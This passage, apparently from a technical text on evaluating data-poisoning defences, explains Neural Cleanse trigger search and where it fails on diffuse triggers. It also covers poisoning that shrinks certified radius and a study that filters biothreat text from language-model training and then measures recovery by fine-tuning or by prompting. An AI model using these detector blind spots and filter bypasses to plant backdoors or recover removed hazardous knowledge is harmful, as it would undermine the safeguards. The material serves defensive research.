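All the measures so far need the real trigger. Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced in 2019, does not. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign clean pictures to that class. It describes a patch by a pattern p and a mask m, whose values run from 0 (keep the original pixel) to 1 (replace it completely), and minimizes

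average loss on the target class of (1 − m)x + mp, plus λ‖m‖₁,

where ‖m‖₁ adds up the mask's values and λ controls how much a small mask matters. A backdoor provides a shortcut to one class, so that class should need an unusually small mask.

Neural Cleanse identifies unusual masks by comparing each mask's size with the median. Suppose the sizes for ten classes are 12, 40, 42, 45, 46, 48, 50, 52, 53 and 55. The median is 47, and the median distance from it is 5. Multiplying that distance by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation and gives 7.4. The smallest mask is 35 below the median, so its anomaly index is 35/7.4, or about 4.7. Neural Cleanse flags small masks with an index above 2. After a successful repair, the flagged class's mask should be about as large as the others.

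This is the backdoor measure closest to the minimum adversarial perturbation. Both measure the smallest change that fools the model, but Neural Cleanse requires the same patch to work on many pictures. On a colour picture with values from 0 to 1, a mask of size 12 changes the three colour channels by at most 36 in total under ℓ1. Every correctly classified picture that the patch sends to a wrong class therefore has an adversarial perturbation of ℓ1 size at most 36. However, a model may need a large patch to fool it on many pictures at once and still have tiny adversarial perturbations around each one.

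The search can also miss triggers that are not small. In experiments by Zhu, Liang and Wu, four of seven triggers succeeded exactly as often after Neural Cleanse as they did in the unrepaired network. This would happen if the method flagged no class and left the network unchanged. All four spread across the picture, so they have no small patch to find.

The result of a trigger search can also depend on the model's robustness. Zhao and Wressnegger cite experiments in which Neural Cleanse easily recovered a complex trigger from an adversarially trained network but not from an ordinary one. A difference in smallest-trigger size between two models may therefore reflect how well the search works on each.

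### Poisoning that lowers certified radius

Some poisoning attacks damage robustness directly. In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021) made barely visible changes to training images, keeping the correct labels, to shrink the smoothed model's certified radius for one chosen class. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they reduced that class's average certified radius by more than 30% while clean accuracy stayed high. The attack worked even when the victim used training methods designed to produce large radii.

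The usual two metrics would not show this, because clean accuracy hardly changes and there is no trigger with which to measure attack success rate. An average over all classes could also hide it. If every class starts with an average radius of 0.50 and one class in ten falls to 0.35, the overall average falls only to 0.485.

For this kind of poisoning, robustness to perturbations is the measure of whether sanitization worked. The natural test is to compare the certified accuracy of each class across smoothed models trained on the poisoned data, the filtered data and, in an experiment, the original clean data. A good filter should bring the damaged class's certified accuracy back to the level reached with clean data.

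### Language models trained on filtered text

Developers of language models also filter training data, often to keep a model from learning dangerous information. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the rest. Because anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model, they measured how much additional training it took to restore the missing knowledge.

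The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of biothreat-related text, more than ten times the resistance achieved by existing methods that try to suppress knowledge after training. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities.

This measure resembles the retuning test for backdoors, and both differ from robustness to input perturbations. The attacker changes the model's weights, and the effort required is measured in training steps or examples, not by a norm or perturbation budget. The attack succeeds if the model answers questions about the removed subject, whereas an adversarial perturbation succeeds if it causes a wrong answer. A model could need a lot of retraining to recover the removed knowledge and still make mistakes on other subjects after a small change to its prompt.

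Changing the input can also defeat the filter without any retraining. When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information in the prompt, the filtered models could use it. This prompt is not a small perturbation, because it supplies the content that the developers removed from the training data.
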